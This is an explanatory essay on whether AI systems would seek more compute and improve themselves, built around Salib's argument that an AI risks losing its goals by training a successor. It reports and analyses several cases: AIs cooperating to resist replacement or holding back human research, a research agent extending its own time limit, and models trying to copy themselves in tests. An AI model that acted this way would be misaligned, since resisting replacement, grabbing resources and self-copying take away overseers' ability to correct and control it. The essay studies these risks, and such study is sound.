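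An AI that trains a successor may also fail to pass on its values. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that it can cast paperclips in moulds and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the original AI cares about bending and would consider the successor a failure. The original AI couldn't simply copy over its preference for bending, which is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

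Salib thinks an AI will probably be able to recognise this danger before it can improve itself, and to improve itself before it can make a stronger AI share its goals. The same order holds for people. Most understand why a stronger AI might be dangerous, a few can build better AI, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling its goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly average human ability, if AIs have any influence over it. If ensuring shared goals is easier than he thinks, an AI could improve itself without this risk, but people could probably solve the problem too.

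This argument is really about new minds, and an AI can use compute in other ways:

| Use of compute | What changes | Risk to the AI's present goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking longer | The same model takes more steps | Low |
| Running copies | More of the same model runs at once | Depends on whether the goal refers to the AI itself |
| Training a successor | A new or retrained model | High, if the new model learns different goals |

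An AI that thinks about a problem for a week instead of an hour still has the same parameters. Salib calls faster hardware a "relatively limited and low-risk" form of self-improvement. But he thinks that a mind running at very high speed might develop different priorities, and that building better hardware might require something as noticeable as a chip factory. Renting ordinary servers would be less noticeable, because companies do it every day.

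The successor problem gives an AI some reason to be careful about copying itself, but much less reason to avoid thinking longer. If an AI wants a disease cured, its copies share that goal and can divide the work, but if it wants to be the one who cures the disease, its copies are rivals. Salib expects the second kind of goal to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. He adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members intended.

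Some readers asked whether an AI could avoid the problem by changing itself instead of building a separate successor. Salib replied on the AI Alignment Forum (as petersalib) that a modified AI could still end up with different goals, and wouldn't want to change back. This is a good answer for retraining, but it hardly applies to some other improvements. If an AI rewrites its software to produce exactly the same outputs with half the computation, it will behave as it did before and have more compute to spare.

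### Is the risk enough to stop an AI?

Salib's argument implies that building a successor is risky, but an AI might accept the risk. Suppose it has a 40% chance of achieving its goal alone, while a successor that shares the goal would have an 80% chance. If the successor is 95% likely to share the goal, building it raises the overall chance to 76%. Building it is worthwhile as long as the successor is more than 50% likely to share the goal. If the AI already had a 79% chance alone, the successor would have to be almost 99% likely to share it.

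Refusing to build a successor won't preserve an AI's influence if people are going to replace it next year anyway. It might do better to help design the replacement, which would then be more likely to share its goals. Salib considers this kind of pressure and suggests that AIs might cooperate to resist it, perhaps more easily if they can read each other's code or if there are only a few of them. They might even try to hold back human research, in which case not wanting a successor would make an AI dangerous.

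Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent has to protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it doesn't, because an agent that changes its goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. For example, a medical student who loses interest in medicine isn't neglecting her ambition to be a doctor, since she no longer has one. If this is right, an AI could build a successor with different goals without being irrational.

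Gallow's calculation supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose an AI with its present desires could choose between two outcomes, but with new desires would always choose the first. The three possible results are the first outcome with its present desires, the second outcome with its present desires, and the first outcome with new desires. If each is equally likely to be the result the AI likes best, it will prefer to keep its desires two times out of three. The student may not be irrational after she changes her mind, but while she still wants to be a doctor, she has a reason to avoid anything likely to end that ambition.

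*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AIs will improve themselves if they can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. It suggests that an AI might learn to edit its own parameters or build a successor that is easier to understand. Either would make it easier to keep the same goals, but nobody knows whether an AI could do either before it could build a stronger successor by ordinary training.

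Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research, so it evidently doesn't refuse to help build better models. This suggests that the successor problem is not slowing progress now, whether because current models lack goals of their own to protect or because they don't act on them. It doesn't refute Salib, because he excludes systems that improve AI as tools, without such goals.

### Signs of resource-seeking so far

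There is little direct evidence on whether AI systems seek more computing power. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported on an AI system it had built to do research. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit instead of making its code faster. More running time meant more compute, which the system sought because it helped with the task. But trying to finish an experiment is very different from building up resources for general use.

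Yufei He and colleagues published a more systematic test in 2025. They compared language models trained mainly by reinforcement learning with models trained on human feedback, using tasks in which a model might pursue goals that nobody had set. They reported cases in which a model told to make money tried to copy itself. These cases show that a model can produce such a plan, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do in ordinary use, because a model in an invented scenario may be continuing a familiar kind of story.

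Researchers could test why an AI seeks compute by offering it extra servers, with a stated penalty for taking them, on some tasks where they would help and others where they would be useless. An agent that took the servers only when the benefit exceeded the penalty would be treating compute as an instrumental goal. One that always took them would be more like the AI that collected too many keys.

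### Developers supply the compute anyway

Chess programs improved as their hardware got faster, although none of them sought faster hardware. People supplied it because they wanted stronger programs.

The same is happening with AI in general on a much larger scale. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Much of it is for data centres and the chips inside them, though some is for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

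Even if a model doesn't seek more compute, developers can use this compute in all the ways an AI might. They can let the model think longer, run more copies of it or train its successor.

Developers may not share an AI's reasons for restraint, either. A 99% chance of success may be enough for a model's own goals, but its developer can sell a more capable model to other customers with harder problems. Developers face a version of the successor problem, since a stronger model may not share their goals. Salib points out that people keep building stronger models despite this danger, partly because they fear their competitors will do so first. He accepts that they could push AI well past human level without help from an AI that wants to improve itself.

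Whether limits on compute would work depends partly on whether the AI itself wants more. If a government capped the compute that companies could use, an AI with no interest in getting more would stay within the cap as long as its developer did. If the AI did want more, the developer would also have to stop it from using customers' servers or renting others with money the AI had earned.
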